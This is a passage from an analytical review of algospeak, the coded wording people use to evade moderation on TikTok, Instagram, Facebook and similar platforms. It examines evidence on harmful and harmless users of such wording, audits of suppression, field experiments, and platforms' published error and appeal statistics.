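The inventors of a word may also be only a small share of its later users. According to Hughes and colleagues, marginalised creators are the main innovators, and the words they coin spread to everyone else once fashionable. A researcher who collected posts containing "unalive" today would find many people with no connection to whoever first needed the word. Studies of new coinages and of common ones could therefore give quite different answers about who uses algospeak.

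### Communities that conceal harm

In February 2012 a Huffington Post article exposed blogs that promoted extreme thinness, and by May Instagram, Pinterest and Tumblr had announced plans to limit such material. Instagram blocked searches for some tags that pro-eating-disorder communities used and put warnings on others. Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016) studied the results in *Thyghgapp*, using 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. They found that members respelled the moderated tags and that the spellings grew more complex over time. Communities that used the respelled tags showed 15–30% more participation and support for eating disorders, and their posts carried more tags about self-harm.

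Instagram had a strong reason to restrict posts that encourage people to starve themselves. Its methods may still have been crude, since blocking a tag also affects people who use it to discuss recovery.

The higher participation doesn't prove that moderation backfired, because it may only reflect who stayed. Suppose a community has 70 casual members who each write 10 comments a month and 30 committed members who each write 14. The average is 11.2. If blocking the tag drives away all the casual members and the others don't change, the average rises 25% to 14, while the total falls from 1,120 comments to 420. People who take the trouble to find a respelled tag are probably more committed than those who don't, so some increase in the average would be likely even if the policy had reduced the community's size and influence.

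Gerrard (2018), in *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media*, reports that some users later began to avoid hashtags and other text that would connect their posts to the subject. A researcher who searched for coded words would miss these posts and might think the community had shrunk.

Short videos make evading moderation easier. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (Shaveet, Sramek and colleagues, 2026) explains how a picture, a song and a caption that are each harmless can together promote an eating disorder. In one example, the word "breakfast" appears over an empty bowl while a slow song about wanting a perfect body plays. Communities also adopt ordinary words and images as signals, because a platform can't block these without blocking everyone else who uses them. If the platform blocks them anyway, it penalises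 people who have never heard of the code, and those people may then start using code of their own.

Shaveet and colleagues want people in recovery and clinicians to work together on a continually updated collection of examples. People in recovery recognise the signals, and clinicians can judge whether a video promotes a disorder. The paper doesn't estimate how common such videos are, but it cites an estimate that TikTok's algorithm delivers over 4,000% more pro-eating-disorder videos to people with eating disorders than to others. If that is roughly right, moderation on this subject produces many false negatives, and the platform's recommendations make them more harmful.

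Opponents of vaccination have used similar methods. In *Folk Theories of Avoiding Content Moderation*, Moran, Grasso and Koltai (2022) analysed posts and short-lived "stories" by a sample of vaccine-opposed Instagram users. The users' tactics included variant spellings of vaccine-related words. As the title suggests, they also relied on folk theories about how moderation works. Sex educators and people spreading medical misinformation may both guess at the rules and complain that they are obscure.

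### Telling the groups apart

The form of a code word does little to distinguish harmless users from harmful ones. Hughes and colleagues note that racists can use the same emoji and creative spellings that Black creators use to discuss racism. These collections also don't show how common each group is, because each set of researchers started with a particular kind of user or post. Outsiders can often observe three other things that are more promising for telling the groups apart.

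One test is whether the plain wording would break a published rule. A film narrator who says that the hero arrived first breaks no rule, and neither does a woman who calls herself a lesbian. By contrast, Gerrard describes users who agree to post cruel comments to one another to encourage starvation, which breaks a rule against promoting self-harm however they spell it. This test would be fairly easy to run on the film recaps because Zhao's dictionary already restores the plain wording. Reviewers could apply Douyin's published rules to a random sample of the restored captions, which would be more informative than using Cizhua and Check51.

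The test is harder to apply between these extremes. Young points out in *@lgosp3@k* that many of TikTok's guidelines forbid a kind of content without saying which words violate them, so a reviewer has to judge the whole post. Gerrard thinks that much eating-disorder content "blurs the line" between promoting harm and describing it. Shaveet and colleagues note that an exercise video may worsen one viewer's body image and leave another's unaffected, a difference that a rule about content cannot easily account for.

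A platform may also have more than one relevant rule. According to PBS, videos that TikTok considers unsuitable for young users are ineligible for recommendation under its guidelines, and these can include videos that express sadness. A man's video about his brother's suicide may therefore be allowed on TikTok but ineligible for recommendation. If TikTok demotes it, a reviewer who checks only the removal rules would wrongly record a false positive, when any overreach lies in the recommendation rule itself.

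The intended audience is a weaker guide. Pro-eating-disorder signals are often meaningless to outsiders, whereas Deutsche Welle chooses altered spellings that strangers will understand. But code for insiders can also be harmless. "Le dollar bean" was a joke among insiders, and gay people had private slang long before the internet, when being understood by the wrong person could be dangerous. Some harmful users also want as large an audience as possible. In *Vaccine Misinformation for Profit*, Moran, Swan and Agajanian followed three prominent anti-vaccine influencers who build communities on Instagram and make money from them. Influencers with something to sell have the same reason as a news organisation to keep their code easy to read.

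Whether people explain the code openly is more revealing, because it suggests whom they are hiding from. The film narrators say the plain word aloud while the caption shows the altered one, so a human moderator watching the video would understand it. Deutsche Welle described its methods to a journalist in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*. People who do this are evading only the software and apparently expect human reviewers not to object. People who also want to hide the meaning from human reviewers have more reason to think those reviewers would remove the post.

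People can also have innocent reasons for secrecy. After the US Supreme Court ended the federal right to abortion in 2022, people on social media began offering help with travel to other states by inviting strangers to go "camping". The phrase became famous almost immediately, and Hughes and colleagues quote Kari Nixon of Whitworth University, who objected, "A code isn't a code if you tell everybody what the code is." Nixon was right if the purpose was to hide from prosecutors. A woman who needs an abortion in a state that forbids it may have good reason to hide from human readers, and her secrecy is not evidence that she is doing wrong. Conversely, a journalist may publish a harmful community's code against its members' wishes, which makes the code look as open as "unalive". An investigator should therefore ask whether anyone has explained the code and, if so, who.

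Even a fairly good sign of this kind would not justify treating unexplained code as harmful. Suppose, using invented figures, that 900 of 1,000 coded posts are harmless and 100 are harmful, and that the code is openly explained for 60% of the harmless posts but only 20% of the harmful ones. That leaves 360 harmless and 80 harmful posts unexplained, so a moderator who removed them all would be wrong about 82% of the time. On a tag where the proportions of harmless and harmful posts were reversed, the same policy would be wrong only about 5% of the time, though it would still remove 40 harmless posts.

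## Audits and field experiments on whether speech is suppressed

YouTube, Meta and TikTok all deny having the lists of banned words that their users are trying to evade. A YouTube spokesperson told the BBC in November 2025 that the site "does not have a list of banned or restricted words", and Meta and TikTok called the idea a myth. All three said they remove or suppress only posts that break their published guidelines, and that they always notify the author.

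Platforms' past conduct gives users some reason to suspect suppression. TikTok moderation rules leaked in 2019 limited the reach of disabled people, targeted "ugly", poor and LGBTQ+ users, and banned "controversial" live streams in which people criticised governments. TikTok replied that the restrictions on these users were a blunt anti-bullying measure it no longer used, and that the live-stream ban was not meant for the American market. In 2023 it admitted having a secret "heating" button that made hand-picked videos go viral. Meta limited political content between 2023 and 2025, though it did so openly.

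None of these interventions was a list of words, so the denials could still be true. Alex Pearlman, a comedian with millions of followers, told the BBC that a company with a heater button must also have a cooler button. That is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't show that TikTok suppressed any particular video. His more specific evidence is that TikTok took down several of his videos about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein on a single day and rejected his appeals, while Instagram and YouTube left the same videos up. He started calling Epstein "the Island Man", but nobody outside TikTok can tell whether it removed the videos because they used Epstein's name.

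### The "music festival" videos

In the summer of 2025, thousands of people posted about demonstrations against raids by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) by calling them a music festival in Los Angeles featuring the singer Sabrina Carpenter. In one video, Johnny Palmadessa stood in front of marching protesters and said he had to call the protest a "music festival" so that the algorithm would show people the video. The Daily Dot quoted a user who was sure of being silenced because protest videos appeared only after a deliberate search.

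The linguist Adam Aleksic said there was no evidence that platforms had suppressed news of the protests. In his view, TikTok stops very political videos from clustering together but generally allows protest coverage, and people overcorrected because they didn't know what it would censor. The coded language then drew viewers who enjoyed being in on the joke. Coded videos did better than plain ones, which convinced people that TikTok was suppressing the plain ones.

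If Aleksic is right, a creator could have tested both wordings, found that the code brought far more views, and wrongly concluded that the plain wording was suppressed. His account doesn't rule out suppression, though, because a lack of evidence means little unless somebody has measured the reach of plainly worded protest videos. Ariana Jasmine Afshar, an activist who posted one of the festival videos, told the BBC she had "no clue" whether the code had helped.

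### Counting the views of political videos

Ibrahim and Girmay set out to measure political suppression on TikTok. They chose 67 accounts, with between about 2,500 and 22 million followers, on opposing sides of three subjects: Donald Trump, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and ICE. From 3 to 28 April 2026 they recorded the public view counts of the accounts' recent videos every hour, collecting 556,946 counts for 2,753 videos. They used the votes of three language models to identify which videos were about one of the subjects, and measured reach as views per thousand followers.

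They first analysed the data as many claims of shadowbanning do, by pooling all the counts from each side and comparing the two pools. The result looked overwhelming. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were really no difference, and researchers usually call anything below 0.05 significant. For Israel and Palestine the p-value was below 10⁻¹⁴⁰, and the side that seemed suppressed was the pro-Palestinian one. The researchers then reduced each account to one number, the median of its videos' peak reach, and compared accounts instead:

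| What counts as one observation | p-value, Trump | p-value, Israel/Palestine |
|---|---|---|
| An account | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| A video | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| A video in one particular hour | too small for the software to represent | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁴⁷ |

The hourly analysis goes wrong because it counts the same information many times. A video with 10,000 views at noon may have 10,040 at one o'clock, so the second count adds almost nothing to the first. Statisticians call this error pseudoreplication. Measuring one Dane and one Swede a thousand times each, for example, would not show that Danes are taller than Swedes. Ibrahim and Girmay calculate that their 173,050 hourly counts of relevant videos carried about as much information as 960 separate videos. The relevant videos came from only a few dozen accounts, which contributed between one and 164 videos each.

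They also tested the methods on data with no real political difference, which they created by shuffling the political labels among the accounts 3,000 times. The pooled method still produced a significant difference in 95% of the shuffles. The account-level method did so in 4%, close to the 5% expected by chance.

The two sides also differed in ways unrelated to their opinions. The median pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the median pro-Israeli one, and views on this subject hardly rose with follower count. If two accounts' videos each get 10,000 views, an account with 20,000 followers gets 500 views per thousand followers and one with 72,000 gets 139, although TikTok has shown their videos equally often. The pro-Palestinian accounts also posted mostly in Arabic, and the researchers first recorded those accounts' videos much sooner after posting, when fewer people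 had had time to watch.

Ibrahim and Girmay don't claim that TikTok treats the two sides equally. They measured the gap in reach with Cliff's delta. If one account is picked at random from each side, delta is the chance that the first has more reach minus the chance that the second does. It was 0.08 for Trump, so a pro-Trump account would have more reach than an anti-Trump one about 54% of the time. The estimate is rough because there were so few accounts. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −0.34 to 0.49. For Israel and Palestine the interval runs from −0.41 to 0.51. These intervals rule out effects larger than about 0.5, where one side's account would have more reach 75% of the time. An effect of 0.3, where it would have more reach 65% of the time, could easily exist.

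In one of the paper's own checks, the researchers adjusted for follower counts and the age of each video and estimated that pro-Trump videos got about 2.3 times as many views as anti-Trump ones. The interval ran from slightly fewer views to six times as many, and a method better suited to small numbers of accounts gave a p-value of 0.22. This is not good evidence of suppression, but it leaves open an effect large enough to halve a creator's audience.

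The one clear difference the study found was that anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian videos earned more likes, shares and saves per view than videos on the other side. Ibrahim and Girmay take this as a sign of keener audiences and as proof that their method can detect a large effect. The second point is sound, but the first is less certain because TikTok might show a demoted video mostly to the creator's own followers, who are more likely to press "like". They concede that higher engagement does not rule out suppression.

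The study's main limitation for algospeak is that it compares opposing sides of a subject. If TikTok demoted every video about Gaza equally, or every video containing the word "killed", both sides would lose reach and no gap would appear. The researchers also did not test individual words. Some of the accounts may already have been using coded language, and if it worked, they would have looked unsuppressed. The study provides almost no evidence on ICE, the subject of the "music festival" videos, because only 21 videos from 11 accounts qualified.

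Auditors have had more success studying stronger forms of shadowbanning. Ibrahim and Girmay cite work by Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes, who repeatedly tested about 25,000 American Twitter accounts and found that shadowbans were rare and mostly affected accounts that behaved like bots. In a national survey, nearly one in ten social media users said they had been shadowbanned. The Twitter findings are some reason to doubt those reports, though the survey covered several platforms and respondents may have meant milder demotion.

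### How people respond when platforms hide posts

Researchers with access to platforms' own data have studied what people do after moderation, though not whether they start writing in code.

Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, report two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours who join under their real names and addresses. Each trial had 100,000 users, and Nextdoor hid offensive content from half of them. In the first trial, in 2022, it hid a comment only after another user had reported it. Many people had already read the comment by then, so views of offensive comments fell by only 12%. In the second, which began in November 2023, Google's Perspective software scored posts and comments for toxicity almost as soon as people wrote them, and Nextdoor hid anything that scored at least 0.7 out of 1.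 Views of offensive posts fell by 95%.

People didn't measurably change how often they visited, how much they read and wrote, or how much offensive content they posted. Of 24 further measures in the two trials, only one changed. The average toxicity of the comments people saw fell slightly in the second trial, which looks more like a direct result of the filter than a change in anyone's habits.

The trials can't show whether authors ignore silent filtering, because they don't compare authors whose posts the platform hid with authors whose posts it left alone. Nextdoor randomised what people saw, so an offensive author in either group lost the same readers, those in the filtered half. This makes the trials good evidence about how readers behave when they see less abuse. Offensive writing was also rare. In the second trial, users wrote an average of about 0.002 offensive comments each, or roughly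 100 in each group of 50,000, so a change of a quarter could have gone unnoticed.

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) used 412 million Facebook comments that American adults posted between June and August 2022. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold from anyone who hadn't chosen to see all comments. It deleted comments that scored above a second, higher threshold and warned the people who posted them.

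The researchers used a method called regression discontinuity, comparing comments that scored just above a threshold with comments that scored just below it. If Facebook deletes at 0.90, for example, a comment at 0.901 is hardly different from one at 0.899 but is much more likely to disappear. Any sudden jump in the commenters' later behaviour at that point is therefore probably due to the deletion. The researchers did not run a randomised trial, partly because leaving some people unmoderated could expose others to harm.

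After Facebook deleted a comment by a user with no recent violations, it hid or deleted about half as many of that user's comments over the next seven days, and the user commented about a third less. After four weeks, these users' commenting had roughly recovered, but Facebook was still hiding or deleting fewer of their comments. Hiding a comment had no significant effect on either measure.

Grüning and Katsaros think the warning explains the difference, since an author who doesn't know that Facebook has hidden a comment can't learn from it. This is the most natural explanation, but the study did not isolate the warning's effect. Facebook hid comments at a lower threshold than it deleted them, so the two groups of comments differed, and deletion is a harsher penalty as well as a more visible one. Testing the explanation would require either deleting or hiding comments, with a warning for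 some authors and none for others.

The "adherence to community guidelines" in the Facebook study's title could also include some successful evasion. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues measured rule-breaking by how often Facebook later acted against the same person. Someone who responded to a warning by writing "unalive" instead of "kill", and avoided detection, would therefore count as following the rules. Neither this study nor the Nextdoor trials measured disguised wording, so it is impossible to say how much evasion the result includes.

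If warnings matter more than silent demotion, we would expect people to adopt coded language mainly after removals and notices, or after hearing about other people's. That fits the TikTok creators whom Klug, Steen and Yurechko interviewed, most of whom had received violation notices. But a creator who makes a living from her videos studies her view counts every day, and may react strongly to a demotion that an ordinary Facebook commenter might never notice.

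### Testing individual words

In March 2022 the German broadcasters NDR and WDR and the news programme Tagesschau tested whether TikTok blocks certain words by posting them in comments. Tagesschau's TikTok team had noticed that other users could not see some of its comments. According to Basic Thinking (2022), a German technology site, the journalists set up several accounts and tested 100 words and combinations of words. In at least three attempts, 19 of them failed to appear.

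DW's *TikTok censoring LGBTQ, Nazi terms in Germany* reports that the blocked words included "gay", "queer", "LGBTQ", "homosexual", "Auschwitz" and the name of the Chinese tennis player Peng Shuai, as well as "porn" and "sex". Users could post comments containing these words as usual, but nobody else could see them. TAG24's *Is TikTok censoring LGBTQ+ phrases with hidden word filters?* adds that TikTok suppressed comments naming cannabis, heroin and other drugs regardless of context.

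TikTok did not dispute the main finding. Basic Tutorials' *TikTok uses word filters in Germany to suppress certain comments* reports that a spokeswoman acknowledged mistakes and confirmed that the company filtered comments automatically. Table.Media's *TikTok filters content in Germany* (2022) notes that TikTok unblocked some of the words after the broadcasters confronted it.

This is much better evidence than a fall in views, because the filter hid the comments completely. A German user who wrote "g@y" in a TikTok comment that month was right to suspect a filter. The admission also helps identify the kind of overreach. If TikTok never meant to hide the word "gay", hiding it was miscalibration. Hiding "sex" may have been a deliberate attempt to protect children, in which case the complaint would be that the rule was overbroad. Hiding either word without telling the commenter raises the question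 of legitimacy.

The test shows that a large platform was recently using filters of the kind that users suspected, and that commenters received no notice. But it covered only comments in one country in 2022, and TikTok may filter comments more crudely than videos. It doesn't show that TikTok demoted videos in which someone said "gay", or that it still hides such comments.

Romano, Faddoul and colleagues tested TikTok's search box at a winter school in Amsterdam in January 2022 for *Mapping Ban and Shadow-Ban on TikTok* (2022). They translated 47 words about sex, nudity and sexuality into eight languages and searched for them through connections that appeared to come from different countries. They counted 197 blocked terms and 276 that gave results. TikTok explained the blocks with one of three messages: that the term violated its guidelines, that it was associated with hateful behaviour,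 or that the user should check the spelling.

The blocks were inconsistent. In Poland a search for "queer" produced the spelling message, while the Polish equivalent of an anti-gay slur gave results. In most other countries it was the other way round. In the three Middle Eastern countries tested, "gay" was searchable in English but not in Arabic. If the spelling message concealed a ban, as Romano and colleagues assume, TikTok was giving users a false reason. But in some languages the search engine may have failed to recognise a word.

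A blocked search term is weaker evidence that posts are suppressed than a hidden comment is, because TikTok might refuse to search for "porn" but still show every permitted video that mentions pornography. Romano and colleagues also tried to test the main feed, using four new accounts that followed either pro-Israeli or pro-Palestinian activists. They looked at the first 20 videos in each feed and took the absence of the pro-Palestinian activists as a sign of a possible shadowban. Four accounts are far too few to establish this, particularly since the pro-Israeli activists they followed were often much more popular.

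### The "Epstein" messages

In January 2026 many American TikTok users found they couldn't send the word "Epstein" in a private message. Days earlier, a group of mostly American investors had taken control of TikTok's US business. NPR's *TikTok investigating why some users can't write "Epstein" in messages* (2026) reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced an inquiry. A TikTok spokesman said the company had no rule against sharing the name in messages and was looking into the problem.

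According to Black Enterprise (2026), Newsom's office also tried to send the word "Epstein" in a TikTok direct message and received a warning that the message could not be sent because it "may violate" the platform's guidelines. But IBTimes UK's *TikTok Probes 'Epstein' Block in DMs* reports that some accounts could send the word, and that TikTok blamed a power outage at a data centre. The Daily Dot's *Gavin Newsom vows to investigate TikTok censoring Trump-critical posts* concluded that the censorship claims appeared to be false and that users testing the app during a wider failure had mistaken isolated glitches for a change in moderation.

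A power cut seems an odd reason for a message to violate the guidelines, but a safety system might block messages whenever it can't check them properly. In that case, other words should have failed too. Thousands of people sending only "Epstein" can't tell whether the name is banned or the messaging system is broken. A better test would be to alternate "Epstein" and "Einstein" several times from the same account, then repeat this from other accounts.

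The cause of the blocking matters a great deal to the charge of political censorship, but less to the charge of miscalibration. TikTok said that its rules allowed the name, so every message it blocked for containing the name was a false positive, whether the reason was a badly chosen word list or a failed server. Someone who got the warning and then wrote "the Island Man" was responding sensibly to the block.

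### Comparing plain and coded posts

Nobody seems to have published a randomised comparison of plain and coded versions of the same post. The nearest thing is a small experiment by Accelerate Change, an American non-profit, before the 2022 midterm elections. Influencers made ten pairs of TikTok videos encouraging people to vote. In one version of each pair they said words such as "voting" and "midterms" aloud, and in the other they held up handwritten signs with the same words. Tubefilter's *Is TikTok suppressing views on voting-related videos?* (2022) reports that the videos got about 370,000 views in total, and that the spoken versions got 65% fewer than the versions with signs.

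TikTok objected that the creators had posted the videos on different days and at different times, and that one of them had deleted a spoken version after it gained 15,000 views. Peter Murray, the organisation's president, replied in Gizmodo's *Researchers Claim TikTok’s Suppressing Get Out The Vote Efforts* that his team had randomised the posting to account for timing. He said the deleted video and its replacement combined still had far fewer views than the version with signs.

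Randomising was the right approach, but the result is fragile. One video can easily get ten times as many views as another by the same person, so with only ten pairs, a single hit could account for most of the difference in total views. The number of pairs in which the signs got more views would be more informative. If the wording made no difference, the signs would get more views in at least nine of the ten pairs only about 1% of the time, but in at least seven about 17% of the time.

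The two versions also differed in ways other than how likely they were to be filtered. Handwritten signs may be more fun to watch than someone talking about the midterms. The signs also showed the supposedly forbidden words in full, and TikTok says it moderates text and images as well as sound. The experiment therefore compared speech with writing rather than plain words with coded ones.

Murray and TikTok also disagreed about what counts as suppression. TikTok told Gizmodo that it had not moderated any of the videos. Murray called this a dodge, because the algorithm could be demoting voting words without doing anything TikTok would call moderation. He may be right, but the videos could also have lost the same views because viewers were bored. If people swipe away when they hear "get out and vote", a system that predicts what they want to watch will stop recommending the video, even if nobody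 at TikTok has ever considered the phrase.

A better experiment would need at least two kinds of script, some about a sensitive subject that the rules allow, such as losing a brother to suicide, and others about a harmless one, such as losing a cat behind a sofa. For each script, the researchers would randomly assign creators to use plain wording or to replace one word with a code word. The harmless scripts would address the "music festival" problem, which is that code words can attract viewers by being funny or put them off by being silly. If code words raise views by 10% on harmless scripts and by 40% on sensitive ones, only the difference might be due to a filter. Each creator should post just one version of a script, because people who have seen the first are likely to skip the second.

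Smaller penalties take more videos to detect. Suppose a fairly good video by a given creator gets about 4.5 times as many views as her typical one (a standard deviation of 1.5 in the natural logarithm of views). Researchers would then need about 32 videos with each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a 65% loss of views, and about 700 to have the same chance of detecting a 20% loss. Including the harmless scripts to correct for the appeal of the code would quadruple the total, to more than 5,000 videos for the 20% loss. A few dozen cooperative creators could therefore check the dramatic claims with little effort, but a modest penalty could remain hidden from outsiders for years.

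A platform could test much more easily whether speech is suppressed. It could run the plain and coded versions of each script through its own classifiers and compare the scores, without posting anything. It could also switch off demotion for a random sample of posts that human reviewers had judged permissible, which would avoid the danger that deterred Horta Ribeiro and colleagues from randomising. Ibrahim and Girmay cite the 2020 US election studies as a precedent, in which researchers changed the Facebook and Instagram feeds of randomly chosen users who had consented.

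In October 2026 Dash proposed that people go back to saying what they mean, partly because disguised spellings defeat the tools some people use to hide distressing subjects from their own feeds. A reader who has blocked "rape" will still see "grape". If many creators took his advice, they would discover whether their plainly worded videos stayed up. They would learn less about demotion, since the creators most willing to try would probably be those with the least to lose, and each would choose when to change their wording.

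## Platforms' own records of mistakes and appeals

Unlike an outsider, a platform can estimate how often it is wrong by having people check a random sample of the posts it removed. Meta now does this and publishes the result. TikTok mostly publishes how many videos it restores, which is not an error rate. The European Union has also begun requiring the largest platforms to report on their automated systems in a common format.

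### Meta's estimates

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would allow more speech and try to make fewer mistakes. In December 2024 it had removed millions of posts a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been wrong. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) repeats this estimate, which excludes action against large-scale spam attacks. The estimate implies that 80–90% of removals were correct under Meta's own rules (a measure called precision).

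Meta kept searching for illegal and severe violations but relied more on users to report lesser ones. By the end of March it had halved its mistakes in the United States, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 75%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide figures, with a precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta had wrongly removed fewer than one in every 1,000 pieces of content posted, but Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, gives Meta's counts of these mistakes as more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or over half a million a day in total.

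Meta's mistake rate held steady in the last quarter of 2025, except when a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives, according to the company's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). By the middle of 2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

Meta may have cut its mistakes largely by removing less. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 150 of them wrongly. If it cuts its mistakes by 75%, about 38 remain, and at 90% precision that means it removes only about 380 posts in total. This calculation can't be exact for Meta, because its 75% figure is for the United States and its 90% figure is worldwide. But a platform that waits for reports will remove fewer innocent posts as well as fewer harmful ones. People who write about suicide benefit from fewer wrongful removals even if precision hardly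 changes.

The worldwide figure is a poor guide to Meta's accuracy on the subjects that people write about in code. According to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025), Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of spam posts each quarter but on fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement. Suppose, with invented rates, that Meta is right about 95% of 300 million posts it treats as spam and 50% of 8 million it treats as violence and incitement. Its overall precision would be 94%, even though half of its actions for violence and incitement would be mistakes. To avoid this problem when it counts false positives, Meta measures precision separately for each kind of harm and then adds up the results. It therefore has figures by subject, at least where its samples are large enough, but it doesn't publish them. For instance, the hateful conduct page of Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement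 Report* covers how much content Meta acted on, how much of it users appealed and how much Meta restored, but not how much Meta acted on by mistake.

According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), Meta's own labellers decide what counts as a mistake by judging each sampled post against its policies. Sometimes two labellers judge the same post and a third person breaks ties. The resulting precision figure measures only how often enforcement followed those policies, so it can't show that a rule is overbroad. The false positive count also covers only removals, so it omits posts that Meta wrongly demoted.

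Other things being equal, removing less should leave more harmful content on a platform. Meta tracks this with prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to posts that break its rules, and has reported little change in most areas. On Facebook, the prevalence of violent and graphic content fell from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16% in late 2025, then rose to 0.20–0.21% by the middle of 2026. On Instagram, it rose by about half in the first six months of 2026, to 0.14–0.15%. The prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook fell over the same months, from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%.

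Since the third quarter of 2025, Meta has credited every fall in prevalence to its technology and attributed the rises mostly to new ways of labelling samples or to real-world events. These explanations may all be right, but outsiders can't check them. Prevalence also depends on the current rules. If Meta decides to allow a kind of insult, views of that insult stop counting as harmful the same day. In March 2026, Meta said it was starting to use AI to measure prevalence as well as to enforce the rules. A code word that its models don't recognise could then be missed both in enforcement and in the count of what Meta failed to remove.

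### Videos that TikTok puts back

TikTok's quarterly reports give the number of videos it removed worldwide and the number it later reinstated. The table's figures for the second quarter of 2025 come from The Daily Star's *TikTok removed over 16 million videos from Bangladesh*, and those for the other two quarters come from IT-Online.

| Quarter | Videos removed | Removed by automation | Reinstated | Reinstated, as a share of removed |
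|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 189 million | 164 million (87%) | 7.4 million | 3.9% |
| October–December 2025 | 175.3 million | 152.6 million (87%) | 8.4 million | 4.8% |
| January–March 2026 | 184.0 million | 178.0 million (97%) | 8.8 million | 4.8% |

In April 2026, TikTok (2026) presented its restoration of fewer than 5% of removed videos as data on the accuracy of its moderation. This figure is at best a minimum for the error rate, because TikTok can reinstate a video only if someone looks at it again, usually after its creator complains. Automation's share of removals rose by ten percentage points between the last two quarters, while the reinstatement rate stayed the same. The software may be as accurate as the people it replaced, or TikTok may be rechecking about as many removals as before and finding about as many mistakes.

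Differences between countries are also hard to interpret. TikTok restored about 3.2% of the videos it removed in Iraq, 4.6% in Egypt and 5.0% in Saudi Arabia, based on figures in TechPlugged's *TikTok Removed 11.7 Million Videos Across the Middle East in Q4 2025*. The rate for Lebanon was about 2.4%, based on figures in Arab News' *TikTok reinforces commitment to a safer digital space in MENA*. Most people in all four countries speak Arabic, so language alone can't explain why the Saudi rate is about twice the Lebanese one. TikTok may make more mistakes in Saudi Arabia, or Saudis may appeal more often.

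### Accuracy figures under European law

Before there was a common template, each company chose how to measure the accuracy and error rates that Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires it to publish. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025), for example, claims an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025. The first reports on the new template cover the second half of that year. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared those of eight platforms, including these four:

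| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% (rounded) | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% (rounded) | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right, including decisions to leave a post alone, and recall is the share of forbidden posts that the software caught. YouTube's row shows that accuracy means little when most posts are innocent. Its software apparently missed more than 99% of the forbidden posts but was still right 98.9% of the time, because leaving an innocent video alone counts as a correct decision. That miss rate is hard to believe, so the company may have calculated recall in an unusual way. YouTube's precision was the lowest of the eight platforms, with about one in seven automated actions wrong.

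TikTok seems to define these terms differently from Facebook. Social Media Today reports that TikTok's software acted on 93.8% of all violating content without human review in the same six months, the same figure TikTok gave for recall. If this isn't a coincidence, TikTok counts only the violations that its software or staff found, so a drug dealer's post whose code word fooled both wouldn't lower its recall. TikTok's accuracy is also within a fraction of a percentage point of what its precision and recall would give if it excluded every innocent post it rightly left up. Facebook must have counted those posts, since otherwise its accuracy would be about 51%. TikTok's apparent fall from 99.2% to 91.8% is therefore more likely due to a change of definition than a sudden decline in its moderation.

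Even one company's figures can disagree. Meta reported a worldwide precision of a little over 90% for Facebook and 87% for Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, but it told European regulators that precision was 96% and 97%, respectively, for the half-year that included that quarter. The European figures cover only automated moderation, while the worldwide ones include mistakes by human reviewers, which may explain the gap. TikTok told European regulators that 2.4% of its automated actions were wrong, yet in the last quarter of 2025 it reinstated twice that share of the videos it removed worldwide. Either its moderation is more accurate in Europe, or videos are harder to moderate accurately than comments and other posts, or TikTok doesn't count every reinstatement as an error.

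The template requires figures for each of the EU's 24 official languages, but only Facebook and Instagram supplied all of them. X covered seven. TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat reported by country instead, so readers can't tell, for example, whether TikTok treats Hungarian speakers in Romania worse than Romanian speakers. Trujillo and colleagues also checked the reports against a public database in which platforms must log each moderation decision. YouTube reported about 30 million actions it took on its own initiative against users' content, but logged only 170,000. The researchers advise against drawing large conclusions from either source without further checks.

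### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems over the Act's first two years, and that platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. That rate covers only contested decisions, and most people never appeal, so it can't be read as the platforms' overall error rate. The eight platforms that Trujillo and colleagues studied logged 630 million decisions in the last six months of 2025. Even if those were the only decisions in the two years, users would have contested only about a quarter of them, and the real share must be far lower.

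People who appeal are more likely than those who don't to have had a post wrongly removed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a platform removes a million posts and is wrong about 100,000 of them, an error rate of 10%. Of the people whose posts were wrongly removed, 8% appeal. Only 2% of the rest do, because most know they broke the rules. That makes 8,000 justified appeals and 18,000 unjustified ones. If the platform decides every appeal correctly, it reverses 8,000 of 26,000 appealed removals, or 31%, and restores 8,000 of the million removed posts, or 0.8%. The reversal rate is about three times the true error rate, and the restoration rate is less than a tenth of it.

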